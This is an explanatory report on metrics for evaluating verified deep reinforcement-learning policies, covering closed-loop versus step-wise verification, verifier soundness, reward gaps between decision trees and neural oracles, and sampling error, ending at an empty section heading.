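# Metrics for evaluating verified deep reinforcement-learning policies

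## Policies, specifications and verifiers

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, its environment changes, and a numerical reward scores the result. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the program has learned. Researchers have trained controllers for robots, cars and games this way. Training aims for a high total reward, usually on average, but a controller with a high average may still do something dangerous. Verification tries to prove mathematically that it won't in any situation within a stated range, including situations nobody thought to simulate.

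Cart-pole is a common test case. A pole is hinged on top of a cart that runs along a short track, and at every step the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) verify decision-tree controllers for this task. In their version, all four numbers start between −0.05 and 0.05. An execution fails if the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre or the pole leans more than 0.2094 radians (12 degrees). Otherwise it runs for 500 steps.

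### The decision process, the policy and the specification

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In cart-pole, the states are all combinations of the four numbers, the actions are "left" and "right", the laws of mechanics determine the next state, and every step before failure earns a reward of 1.

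*Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines the return from step t as the discounted sum r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. With γ = 1, the return of a cart-pole execution is the number of steps the pole stays up, at most 500.

A policy π maps each state to an action. In deep Q-learning, a common training method, the network takes the state as input and produces one score per action, estimating the return expected after that action. The policy takes the action with the highest score. A policy's expected return is its return averaged over starting states and chance. With a reward of 1 per step, a policy that survives all 500 steps in 998 of 1,000 executions and fails at step 50 in the other two has an average return of 499.1, which looks close to perfect.

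A specification says what must hold whatever the reward. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe the usual language for it, temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary true-or-false statements. For cart-pole, with x for the cart's position and θ for the pole's angle, the safety requirement reads

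□ ( |x| ≤ 2.4 and |θ| ≤ 0.2094 ).

An "always" requirement is that nothing bad ever happens, while an "eventually" requirement is that something good happens at some point, such as an underpowered car in a valley reaching the top of the hill.

### One decision or a whole execution

Verification can check two different kinds of property. The first, a step-wise property, concerns a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) writes it as a triple of the network f, a set X of inputs, and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy violates the property exactly when f(x) is in Y for some x in X.

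In a cart-pole example, the cart stands still at the centre and the pole leans 0.15 radians to the right. X is a box of ±0.01 around this state in all four dimensions. The forbidden action is "left", because only a push to the right brings the cart back under the pole. Y therefore contains every output in which "left" scores at least as high as "right". Checking this property requires only the network, not a model of how the cart moves.

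A closed-loop property concerns the policy and its environment together. Write F for one step of the environment, so that the next state is s(t+1) = F(s(t), π(s(t))). The property, in the form König and colleagues use, is

for every starting state s(0) in S₀ and every t ≤ n, the state s(t) is safe,

where S₀ is the starting set and n the horizon.

A policy can satisfy the step-wise property and still fail the closed-loop one. Suppose the network balances the pole around a lean of 0.05 radians to the right instead of the vertical. At a lean of 0.15 radians, it correctly pushes right everywhere in the box. But a pole keeps a constant lean only while the cart accelerates in the same direction, here at 9.8 × tan(0.05) ≈ 0.49 metres per second squared. Starting from rest, the cart covers 2.4 metres in √(2 × 2.4 / 0.49) ≈ 3.1 seconds. At cart-pole's usual 50 decisions a second, the cart runs off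 the track after about 156 steps, even though the pole is well inside its limit and every checked decision is correct.

The closed-loop property does not imply the step-wise one either. If the pole never leans as far as 0.15 radians in any execution from S₀, a wrong choice at that angle violates the step-wise property but does not affect the closed-loop one.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype compressed its large table of turn advisories into 45 small neural networks, which became a standard benchmark for verifiers. Most of these benchmarks check step-wise properties, such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, command a turn". Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop instead. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder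 that flies straight, and worked backwards from the collision states. Their search usually took less than a minute to find a starting state from which the original networks led to a near mid-air collision. In one of these encounters, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

Random simulation rarely found such cases. When the two aircraft were also closing vertically, Bak and Tran found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters, or roughly one in 21 million. Searching for failures in this way is called falsification. Any failure it finds is real, but finding none does not prove that the policy is safe.

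### Proved, violated, unresolved

A verifier checks a closed-loop property over all starting states at once by working with sets of states. It begins with S₀ and computes the set of states reachable under the policy after one step, then after two, and so on up to n. These reachable sets are usually too complicated to store exactly, so the verifier replaces each with an over-approximation, which is a simpler set that contains it, such as a box.

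Suppose at step 40 the true range of the pole's angle is −0.08 to 0.19 radians, and the computed range is −0.10 to 0.20. The computed range is within the limit of 0.2094, so the true range is too. If the computed sets contain no unsafe states at any step up to n, the verifier has proved the property.

If the computed range is instead −0.10 to 0.22, it overlaps the unsafe region between 0.2094 and 0.22, but no execution goes there because the true range still ends at 0.19. The verifier has no access to the true range, so overlap alone does not show whether the failure is real or a product of the verifier's rounding up.

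Step-wise checks have the same problem with scores. In an example from Landers and Doryab, the score for "left" lies in [0.25, 1.5] and the score for "right" lies in [0.3, 1.9]. Because the ranges overlap, they do not determine which action has the higher score.

A verdict of "violated" normally requires a counterexample, which is a concrete starting state from which the real policy enters the unsafe set. Marzari and colleagues also define a violation as the case where the whole computed output set lies inside the forbidden region. This condition is sufficient for a violation but not necessary, so the test would miss a policy that violates the property on a tenth of the inputs.

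Everything else is unresolved, because the bounds were too loose or time or memory ran out. An unresolved result means only that a particular verifier failed to settle the property, which may still be true or false. In the results of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), many problems have a solving time for a few tools and a dash for the rest. "UNSAT" in those results means that the property was proved, because the tool searched for a violating input and established that none can exist.

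Papers label results differently, which can mislead readers. König and colleagues report only "safe" and "unsafe". A "safe" result is proven, but "unsafe" covers any overlap, so an "unsafe" result without a concrete failing execution should be counted as unresolved. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) warns of the same problem in solvers that return "violated" based on an over-approximated set.

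### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it settles every property, given enough time and memory. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unresolved" would be sound.

Authors disagree about whether a verifier that raises false alarms can be called sound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound only if both its proofs and its counterexamples are genuine. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) requires only that every property the verifier declares true is true. The cart-pole verifier in *VESPA* meets only the weaker definition. The weaker definition is more common in work on over-approximation, and this report uses it from here on.

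Soundness is also a mathematical claim that may not hold for the running system. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that a proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not carry over to a deployed copy that rounds its numbers differently. A verifier that is sound in theory can still have bugs, which *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation even for a single decision. Most of the networks being verified use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive (active) and zero otherwise (inactive). If every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, and solving a standard linear program quickly shows whether any input violates the property. However, m ReLUs have 2^m possible combinations of active and inactive states.

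No known method avoids this growth in the worst case, and there is a good reason to expect that none will. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired an earlier proof from 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. The hardness half of the argument translates a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and a fast general method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted one. The translation goes like this:

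- Each logical variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- A clause "x or y or z" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z). This equals 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- The network adds up its clauses. With k clauses, the sum reaches k exactly when the assignment satisfies them all.
- Inputs are real numbers, so something must rule out values like 0.5. For a small constant ε, the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) equals ε only when x is 0 or 1, and the property demands that value for each input.

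A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an output is possible could also solve 3SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. This is a worst-case result, and many individual networks are easy to verify.

Verification is harder in closed loop. Following a network of m nodes through t decisions amounts to checking one network of t·m nodes, which raises the worst case from 2^m to 2^(t·m), as Landers and Doryab note. Without a step limit, no algorithm can solve the problem in general. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) build a network that carries out one step of a simple computer with two counters, in an environment that only returns the network's output as the next state. Deciding whether this loop ever reaches a given state then amounts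 to deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. So no sound verifier can be complete for unlimited horizons, which is one reason many closed-loop proofs cover only a fixed number of steps, n.

### Families of method

Constraint solving encodes the network and the negation of the property as one set of logical and linear conditions, and a general-purpose solver either finds an input that meets them all or shows that there is none. Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds layer by layer through the network, and branch and bound splits the problem into smaller pieces wherever those bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds. Reachability analysis propagates sets of states through the policy and environment step by step, as in the cart-pole example.

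Another approach uses certificates, which can cover an unlimited horizon. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next, so no execution can enter the unsafe set. A Lyapunov function shows that the system settles at its target, because the function's value decreases all the way there. Both methods require finding such a function first, and if the function is a neural network, it must also be verified. Probabilistic methods give up certainty to scale better. They bound the chance of a violation or give guarantees that hold only with a stated confidence.

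Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they are step-wise or multi-step (their term for closed-loop), and how strong their guarantees are. They also mark whether a tool works on trained policies without much reformulation. Most of the tools in their table verify single decisions. Only three are multi-step: a Lyapunov method, a runtime monitor based on barrier functions, and a probabilistic method for temporal logic.

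The most useful metrics depend on the method. For methods that simplify or shield a policy, Landers and Doryab recommend measuring the reward lost and the number of violations. For reachability analysis and model checking (an exhaustive search of a system's possible transitions), they list verification time, unresolved properties and bound tightness. Later work also measures what fraction of a region the policy gets wrong and how many steps a proof covers. Measurements of a verifier come from running it on particular policies, so two verifiers can be compared fairly only on the same policies and hardware.

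| Metric | Question it answers | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | How much expected return does the verified policy give up against a named reference policy? | Policy |
| Violation frequency | In what share of executions does the policy break the specification? | Policy |
| Violation rate | In what share of a set of states, by volume, does the policy choose a forbidden action? | Policy |
| Extent of the proof | Which horizon, starting states and environment model does the proof cover? | Both |
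| Verification time | How long does the verifier take to reach a verdict? | Verifier |
| Unresolved properties | How many properties does the verifier neither prove nor refute? | Verifier |
| Bound tightness | How close are the computed bounds to the true values? | Verifier |
| Shield interventions and running cost | How often does a shield replace the policy's action, and what does it cost while the policy runs? | Policy, with its shield |

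## Reward gap

Policies that are easy to verify tend to be simple, and simple policies may earn less. Changing a policy so that it meets a specification can also cost reward. The reward gap measures this cost. With J(π) for the expected return of a policy π,

reward gap = J(reference policy) − J(verified policy),

so a positive gap means that the verified policy earns less than the reference.

Suppose a neural network keeps the pole in cart-pole upright for 480 steps on average, and a verified decision tree that imitates it averages 468. The tree's gap to the network is 12 steps. The best possible policy lasts all 500 steps, so the tree's gap to the optimum is 32 steps. A reward gap therefore means little unless the reader knows which policy it is measured against.

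### Choosing a reference

The reward gap is usually measured against the oracle, the unverified network that the verified policy imitates. It can also be measured against the best of all policies, the best policy that meets the specification, or the best policy within a class that the verifier can handle, such as trees with at most eight leaves. Anyone who knows the returns of these last three policies can split the gap to the optimum into parts.

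| Policy | Expected return | Lost against the row above | Name of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all policies | 100 | – | – |
| Best policy that meets the specification | 94 | 6 | Price of the specification |
| Best small tree that meets the specification | 91 | 3 | Price of the restricted class |
| The verified tree that training produced | 88 | 3 | Learning shortfall |

The total gap is 12. None of the losses can be negative, because each row's policy comes from a subset of the policies allowed in the row above. Better training could recover at most the learning shortfall. Larger trees might recover some of the loss from restricting the policy class, though they usually take longer to verify. The loss from the specification can be recovered only by relaxing the requirement.

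The split of the reward loss between the class restriction and the specification depends on the order of the table's rows. Suppose the best small tree, safe or unsafe, earns 95. Restricting the class first then lowers the reward by 5, and adding the specification lowers it by another 4, compared with 3 and 6 in the table. The total loss is 9 in either order.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the performance lost by restricting the policy class is known exactly. A robot crosses a slippery maze in which every move has a 10% chance of going astray. The optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, but representing it takes a tree of depth 4, which makes up to four tests before picking an action. The best tree of depth 2 averages 13.3 steps. The task has no separate specification, so the 0.5-step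 difference comes entirely from limiting the tree to depth 2.

The optimal return is unknown for most continuous control tasks, but in cart-pole it is 500, because episodes last at most 500 steps. Reward also stops at the first failure, so a policy that always earns 500 is safe for all 500 steps, and the safety specification does not lower the optimal return. When König and colleagues fine-tuned cart-pole trees for safety, the trees' mean return fell from 496 to 423, but the specification did not require that loss.

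### Negative gaps

An oracle need not be optimal, safe or small, so it has no fixed position in the table. If the oracle in the example earns 86, the tree's gap to it is −2, even though the tree is 12 points short of the optimum.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid by switching connections at its substations. They then fitted a 100-leaf decision tree to the network's choices. Over 100 held-out episodes, the network's average return was 4,529.9 and the tree's was 5,584.0, so the reward gap (network minus tree) was −1,054.1. The tree kept the grid running to the three-week limit in 59 episodes, while the network did so in 37.

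Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons. The network's training had only partly converged, and it chose among likely actions at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. They also trained the tree only on stressed states, in which at least one line was above 85% of its capacity, so its leaves covered decisions that mattered. They did not formally verify the tree.

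A network that outputs action probabilities can serve as an oracle in two ways, either by sampling from those probabilities or by always taking the most probable action. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) notes that either oracle can have the higher return, because the most probable action is not necessarily the most valuable one. Evaluations that report a gap to the network should therefore specify how it chose its actions.

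### VIPER: extracting a tree from a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an early and still widely used baseline for turning a neural policy into a tree that a verifier can handle. It works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy for M executions and record the states it visits. In the first round, the current policy is the oracle.
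2. Label each state with the action the oracle would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from all the data, picking states more often where a mistake would be expensive.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample with CART, a standard tree-fitting method. This tree is the current policy in the next round.

After N rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation.

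This way of collecting data and labels comes from DAgger, an earlier imitation algorithm. A tree trained only on the oracle's executions never learns to recover from its own mistakes, because the oracle doesn't make them. DAgger therefore runs the student and labels the states it visits with the actions the oracle would take there.

VIPER adds the weighting in step 3. Let V(s) be the return that the oracle would still collect from state s, and Q(s, a) the return if the policy takes action a once and the oracle then takes over. The weight of a state is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions, which is the return lost by taking the worst action. In cart-pole, when the pole is upright and the cart is at rest in the centre, the oracle can easily recover from a push either way, so the weight is close to zero. Near the angle at which the pole can no longer be saved, the weight is almost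 equal to the remaining return. For networks that output only action probabilities and have no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead.

### The gap as a sum of losses

The weighting rests on an exact relation, often called the performance-difference lemma. Define the loss of policy π at step t as

loss = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)),

with V and Q counted over the steps that remain. This is the return that π gives up by choosing its own action once instead of the oracle's. For executions of T steps, the lemma states that

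J(oracle) − J(π) = T × (average loss over all steps, in the states that π visits).

The proof takes a few lines. By definition, Q(s, π(s)) is the reward for this step plus the expected value V of the next state. The loss at step t is therefore, on average, V at step t, minus the reward, minus V at step t + 1. In the sum over all steps, each V after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. V at the end of the execution is zero. What remains is V at the start, which is the oracle's return, minus all the rewards that π collected. (Bastani and colleagues write J for cost instead of return, which reverses the signs.)

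Suppose a cart-pole execution has T = 500 and an oracle that never fails. The tree matches the oracle for 300 steps, then pushes the wrong way at a critical moment. The oracle would have earned another 200 from there, but after the wrong push even the oracle could keep the pole up for only 10 more steps, so the loss at that step is 190. If the tree then does as well as possible, the pole falls after 310 steps. The average loss is 190 / 500 = 0.38, and 500 × 0.38 gives the reward gap of 190, all of which comes from the one wrong push.

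The proof never uses the assumption that the oracle is optimal. If the oracle is not optimal, the tree may choose an action with a higher Q-value than the oracle's choice. The loss in that state is then negative, and enough such states make the gap negative.

Bastani and colleagues also bound the gap in advance. Let ε be the lowest average weighted error that any policy in the class could achieve on the states collected over all rounds. With high probability, at least one of the policies produced during those rounds has a gap to the oracle of at most T × ε, plus a term that grows at most logarithmically. DAgger's earlier bound was u × T × ε, where ε is an unweighted error rate and u is the most reward that can be lost through one wrong action. In cart-pole, a single wrong push can lose all the remaining reward, so u grows with T and the bound grows with T². The new bound grows only linearly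 with T if the policy is accurate in the critical states.

The bound is more useful for explaining the method than for certifying a tree. It requires a number of rounds proportional to T², which is a million for 1,000-step executions, while VIPER's main experiment used 80 rounds. It also assumes a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have, so it strictly covers only Q-DAgger, a related algorithm of which VIPER is a heuristic version. If the policy class is too small to imitate the oracle well, ε is large and the bound is loose.

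### Why agreement with the oracle is a poor substitute

Counting how often a tree picks the oracle's action is easier than measuring return. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, measures tree quality by the share of 20,000 held-out states in which the tree and the network agree. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the worse of two policies scores higher on this measure.

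The states form a line, numbered from −k to k, and the policy starts in the middle. The horizon is T = 3(k + 1). The right-hand end pays T − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The largest reward, T, lies below the second-to-last state on the left. The optimal policy walks left to that state and then goes down. Take k = 99, so that T = 300, and α = 0.5:

- "Always left" makes 100 decisions and agrees with the optimal policy in 99 of them. It fails to turn down at the one state where it should, walks off the left end and earns 0.
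- "Always right" agrees with the optimal policy in 1 of its 100 decisions, the last. It earns 299.5 out of a possible 300.

The lemma gives average losses of 300 / 300 = 1 for "always left" and 0.5 / 300 for "always right", which ranks the two policies correctly.

The power-grid study has a milder version of the same effect. Dmitruka and Freivalds also fitted a random forest of 100 voting trees. The single tree agreed with the network's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, and the forest did so in only 63.3%, yet their mean returns were 5,584.0 and 5,580.6.

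Agreement can still give a weak guarantee. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* distils a network into an ordered list of rules and proves that the rules lose at most 2·R·ε / (1 − γ)² in return, where R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the share of states in which the rules and the network disagree, weighted by how often the network visits them. In a finite model ε can be computed exactly, which makes the bound a certificate rather than an estimate. But with R = 1 and γ = 0.99 the bound is 20,000 × ε. Rewards between −1 and 1 give returns between −100 and 100, so no gap can exceed 200, and the bound already reaches 200 at ε = 1%. The bound is this loose because it must cover cases like "always left", where one wrong decision loses everything.

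### VIPER's results

The largest verification experiment in the 2018 paper used the Atari game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. The policy's input was the positions and motion of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. The oracle, a deep Q-network, averaged 21.0 over 50 executions. VIPER extracted a tree with 769 nodes that also scored 21.0, so the reward gap was zero. DAgger, without VIPER's weighting, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. The ratio was larger for a score of 20, which took VIPER 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459.

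Bastani and colleagues then measured the tree's robustness at five random states, meaning how far every input can move before the tree might change its action. Each calculation took under 2.9 seconds. They also trained a separate neural policy and ran Reluplex, then a leading verifier for ReLU networks, on the same five states. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The tree's results were precise to within 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.1 for the network. The comparison shows that trees were much easier to check in 2018, but it involves two different policies and an old verifier, so the speed ratio does not carry over to current tools.

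Robustness does not measure whether a policy wins. Proving that a policy never loses requires a model of the game, which the authors did not have for Atari Pong. They wrote a simpler version in which a ball bounces around a box and the paddle guards the bottom edge. Their network scored a perfect 250 over 50 executions, and the extracted tree, with 31 nodes, also played perfectly. Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, nevertheless found that the policy can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle may oscillate and miss it.

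The original network did not lose from that start, though it might have lost from others. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix the failure either by adding a node at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the faulty region or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either change, the solver proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

Cart-pole gave a similar result for a different property. A tree with 3 nodes achieved this version's maximum return of 200. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up in a task where the cart also moves right, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the mechanics. The authors then tried to prove stability, which requires the pole and cart to settle at the target. Both the tree and its oracle had perfect returns, but neither was stable, because the reward only requires the pole not to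 fall. The authors had to extract a new tree from a controller designed for stability. Using a polynomial approximation of the mechanics, they proved in 3.9 seconds that the system with this tree settles at the target if it starts within 0.03 of it in every dimension.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports another difference that return does not capture. A network and the tree distilled from it both balanced an inverted pendulum for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. The network applied smooth forces, while the tree switched rapidly between extreme ones. The reward counts only steps survived, so it does not penalize this switching, which might wear out a motor much faster.

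VIPER's hardest task was half-cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The decision tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network, a gap of 175, or 4.2%. Bastani and colleagues did not verify this tree.

The half-cheetah gap looks much worse in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026). The paper's tree, limited to 1,024 leaves, earned 5,023 against 8,898 for its network, a loss of 44%. But 5,023 is more than either VIPER's tree or its oracle earned. The simulator versions may differ, so the returns are only roughly comparable. Still, much of the difference between 4% and 44% comes from the quality of the oracle, because a small gap is easy to achieve with a weak oracle.

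### The best tree of a given size

The reward gap between a tree and its oracle does not show whether a better tree of the same size exists. If a depth-3 tree earns a third less return than the oracle, depth 3 may be too shallow, or the training method may have missed a much better depth-3 tree.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, answer this for small finite problems with OMDT. This method writes the search for the best tree as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One set of variables counts how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is found by multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results. Constraints keep the counts consistent with the environment, so that a policy leaves each state as often as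 it starts there or arrives. Yes-or-no variables represent the test at each node of the tree and the action at each leaf, and force the count to zero for any action the tree does not choose.

The solver keeps the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size. When that tree's return is within 0.01% of the bound, the solver has proved the tree optimal for its size.

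Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 problems, using trees of depth 3 (at most eight leaves) and allowing each method up to two hours. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1. VIPER had an optimal oracle for each problem, so its gap to the oracle was also its gap to the optimum. The problems have no separate specification, so the gap has only two parts.

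| Problem | VIPER | OMDT | Proved best for its size? | Price of depth 3 | VIPER's learning shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.83 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 | Yes | 0 | 0.66 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 | No | At most 0.32 | At least 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 0.80 | 0.43 | No | At most 0.20 | Unknown |

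On the 4 × 4 frozen lake, a grid where the player slides around holes towards a goal, VIPER's gap to the oracle is 0.33. The limit of eight leaves accounts for only 0.04 of this and poor training for the other 0.29, so a comparison with the oracle alone could wrongly suggest that an eight-leaf tree can't do the job. XOR is a more extreme case because a perfect depth-3 tree exists, yet the problem is notoriously hard for methods that build trees one split at a time.

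Vos and Verwer attributed VIPER's poor result on the 12 × 12 lake to its imitation of the oracle. The oracle often crosses the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER's tree uses leaves to copy the oracle's actions there. But the tree is too simple to follow the oracle's route, so the agent never reaches that side, those leaves are wasted, and the agent falls into holes on the left. OMDT maximises return directly and uses its leaves for states that its own tree visits.

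OMDT did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of the 13 problems, but proved its tree optimal on only 7. Tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, was too large for OMDT, whose tree scored 0.43 compared with 0.80 for VIPER's. OMDT also needs a complete model of the environment, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator.

Later tools handle larger models. Andriushchenko and colleagues search sets of trees and discard a set once they can show that even a less restricted policy could not beat the best tree found so far. On their 11 larger models, OMDT never found a better tree than theirs at any depth up to 8. Their tool also usually reached its 20-minute limit, so most of these trees are good but not proved optimal. The tool can also shrink an existing tree. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, it cut a tree from 236 decision nodes to 22 while losing less than 1% of the optimal performance.

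In *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026), the user first sets the largest acceptable gap to the optimum, ε, and the tool looks for a small decision tree that stays within it. A model checker calculates the tree's value, and if the gap is too large, the tool simplifies less and tries again. In the paper's example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and the value is its probability of success. A tree that copies the optimal policy exactly has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that never affect the outcome reduces this to 21, and accepting ε = 0.001 reduces it to 5.

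With ε = 0.01, a single-node policy was enough in 18 of the 38 benchmarks. Such a policy always takes the same action, or a random one where that action is unavailable. A near-zero gap on one of these 18 benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method can find good policies.

Some methods have no oracle. SYMPOL, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), trains a decision tree directly by trial and error, the way other methods train a neural network. For such methods, the natural reference is the optimum, if known, or a network trained on the same task.

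### Sampling error

Model checkers can compute expected return for finite models. In most other work it is an average over a limited number of executions, so the gap has a margin of error. If the returns of two policies have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over n₁ and n₂ independent executions, the standard error of the gap is

√( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ ),

and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

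In the power-grid study, the standard deviations over 100 episodes each were 2,489.7 for the network and 2,253.3 for the tree. The standard error of the gap is therefore √(2,489.7²/100 + 2,253.3²/100) ≈ 336. The 95% interval for the gap of −1,054 is about −1,712 to −396, so the tree very probably earns more on this set of scenarios, but the size of its lead is uncertain by a factor of about four.

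Because both policies faced the same scenarios, the standard error is better calculated from the difference between their returns in each scenario. Some scenarios are hard for every policy, and subtracting removes that shared variation, so the interval is usually narrower than if the returns were treated as independent.

Detecting a small reward gap takes many executions. Ringer and Tokic's cart-pole tree averages 488 ± 59, while its network scores a perfect 500. If 59 is the standard deviation between executions, 100 executions give a standard error of 5.9, and the gap of 12 is only just distinguishable from zero. With 1,000 executions, the standard error falls to 1.9. VIPER's half-cheetah returns are reported without any spread, so the gap of 175 may be noise.

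The formula is unreliable when every execution in the sample succeeds. The measured standard deviation and standard error are then both zero, but the policy may still fail on rare occasions. A policy that fails in 1% of executions has a 61% chance of completing 50 executions without a failure (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

A "±" can also refer to different kinds of variation. Vos and Verwer give the standard error over three repeats of each experiment, which shows how reliably the method produces good trees. For a particular verified policy, the relevant figure is the spread between executions of that one tree, which shows how precisely its return is known. Selection also adds bias. If someone produces 80 trees and keeps the one with the highest measured return, part of its lead is probably luck, so the final figure should come from fresh executions.

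### Percentages and reward scales

Papers often give the gap as a percentage of the reference's return. This works when zero has a natural meaning, as with steps, money or probabilities, but many reward functions have no such zero. For example, if the reference returns 100 and another policy returns 88, both over executions of exactly 100 steps, the gap is 12%. Adding 1 to the reward at every step changes the returns to 200 and 188 and the gap to 6%, although the policies behave the same and the same one is better. Subtracting 1 instead gives returns of 0 and −12, and the percentage is undefined because the reference's return is zero.

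Ringer and Tokic's results show what this does to real comparisons. The last column here divides the gap by the network's return.

| Task | Tree | Network | Gap | Gap as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 488 | 500 | 12 | 2% |
| Half-cheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 | 3,875 | 44% |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 | 2,102 | 54% |
| Lunar lander | 233 | 149 | −84 | −56% |
| Pendulum | −207 | −174 | 33 | −19% |

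The tree beat the network in lunar lander but not in pendulum, even though the percentages for both tasks are negative. In pendulum all rewards are zero or below, and dividing by a negative return flips the sign, so a negative percentage there means that the tree did worse.

A policy can also be judged against a fixed pass mark. The software library that supplies these tasks defines a return at which some of them count as solved, but it defines none for Walker2d, a walking robot. Ringer and Tokic set the mark at 1,500, the return they associate with steady forward walking. The tree passes with a return of 1,815, although this is less than half its network's return.

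The 0-to-1 scale in the OMDT comparison avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero. It is

(J(π) − J(random)) / (J(optimum) − J(random)),

and adding a constant to every return, or multiplying all returns by a positive number, leaves it unchanged. If a random policy earns 60 in the example with returns of 100 and 88, the score is 28 / 40 = 0.70. The policy loses 30% of what is achievable beyond random behaviour, compared with the 12% that the raw returns suggest.

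The score still depends on how badly random actions perform. When they do nearly as well as the optimum, the denominator is small and trivial differences look large. The score can also be negative, which means the policy did worse than random. In a game where a tiger hunts an antelope, VIPER's depth-3 tree scored −0.10, while OMDT found a tree of the same depth that scored 0.52.

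## Counts of violating executions

A policy with no reward gap can still violate its specification. The simplest way to measure how often it does is to run it many times and count the executions that contain a violation. If there are k such executions out of N, then k is the violation count and k/N estimates the violation frequency, the probability that a single execution violates the specification. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, counts an execution as safe only if every state in it satisfies every constraint. Some papers, including *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), call this frequency the "violation rate", a term that elsewhere means a share of states by volume.

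### What papers count

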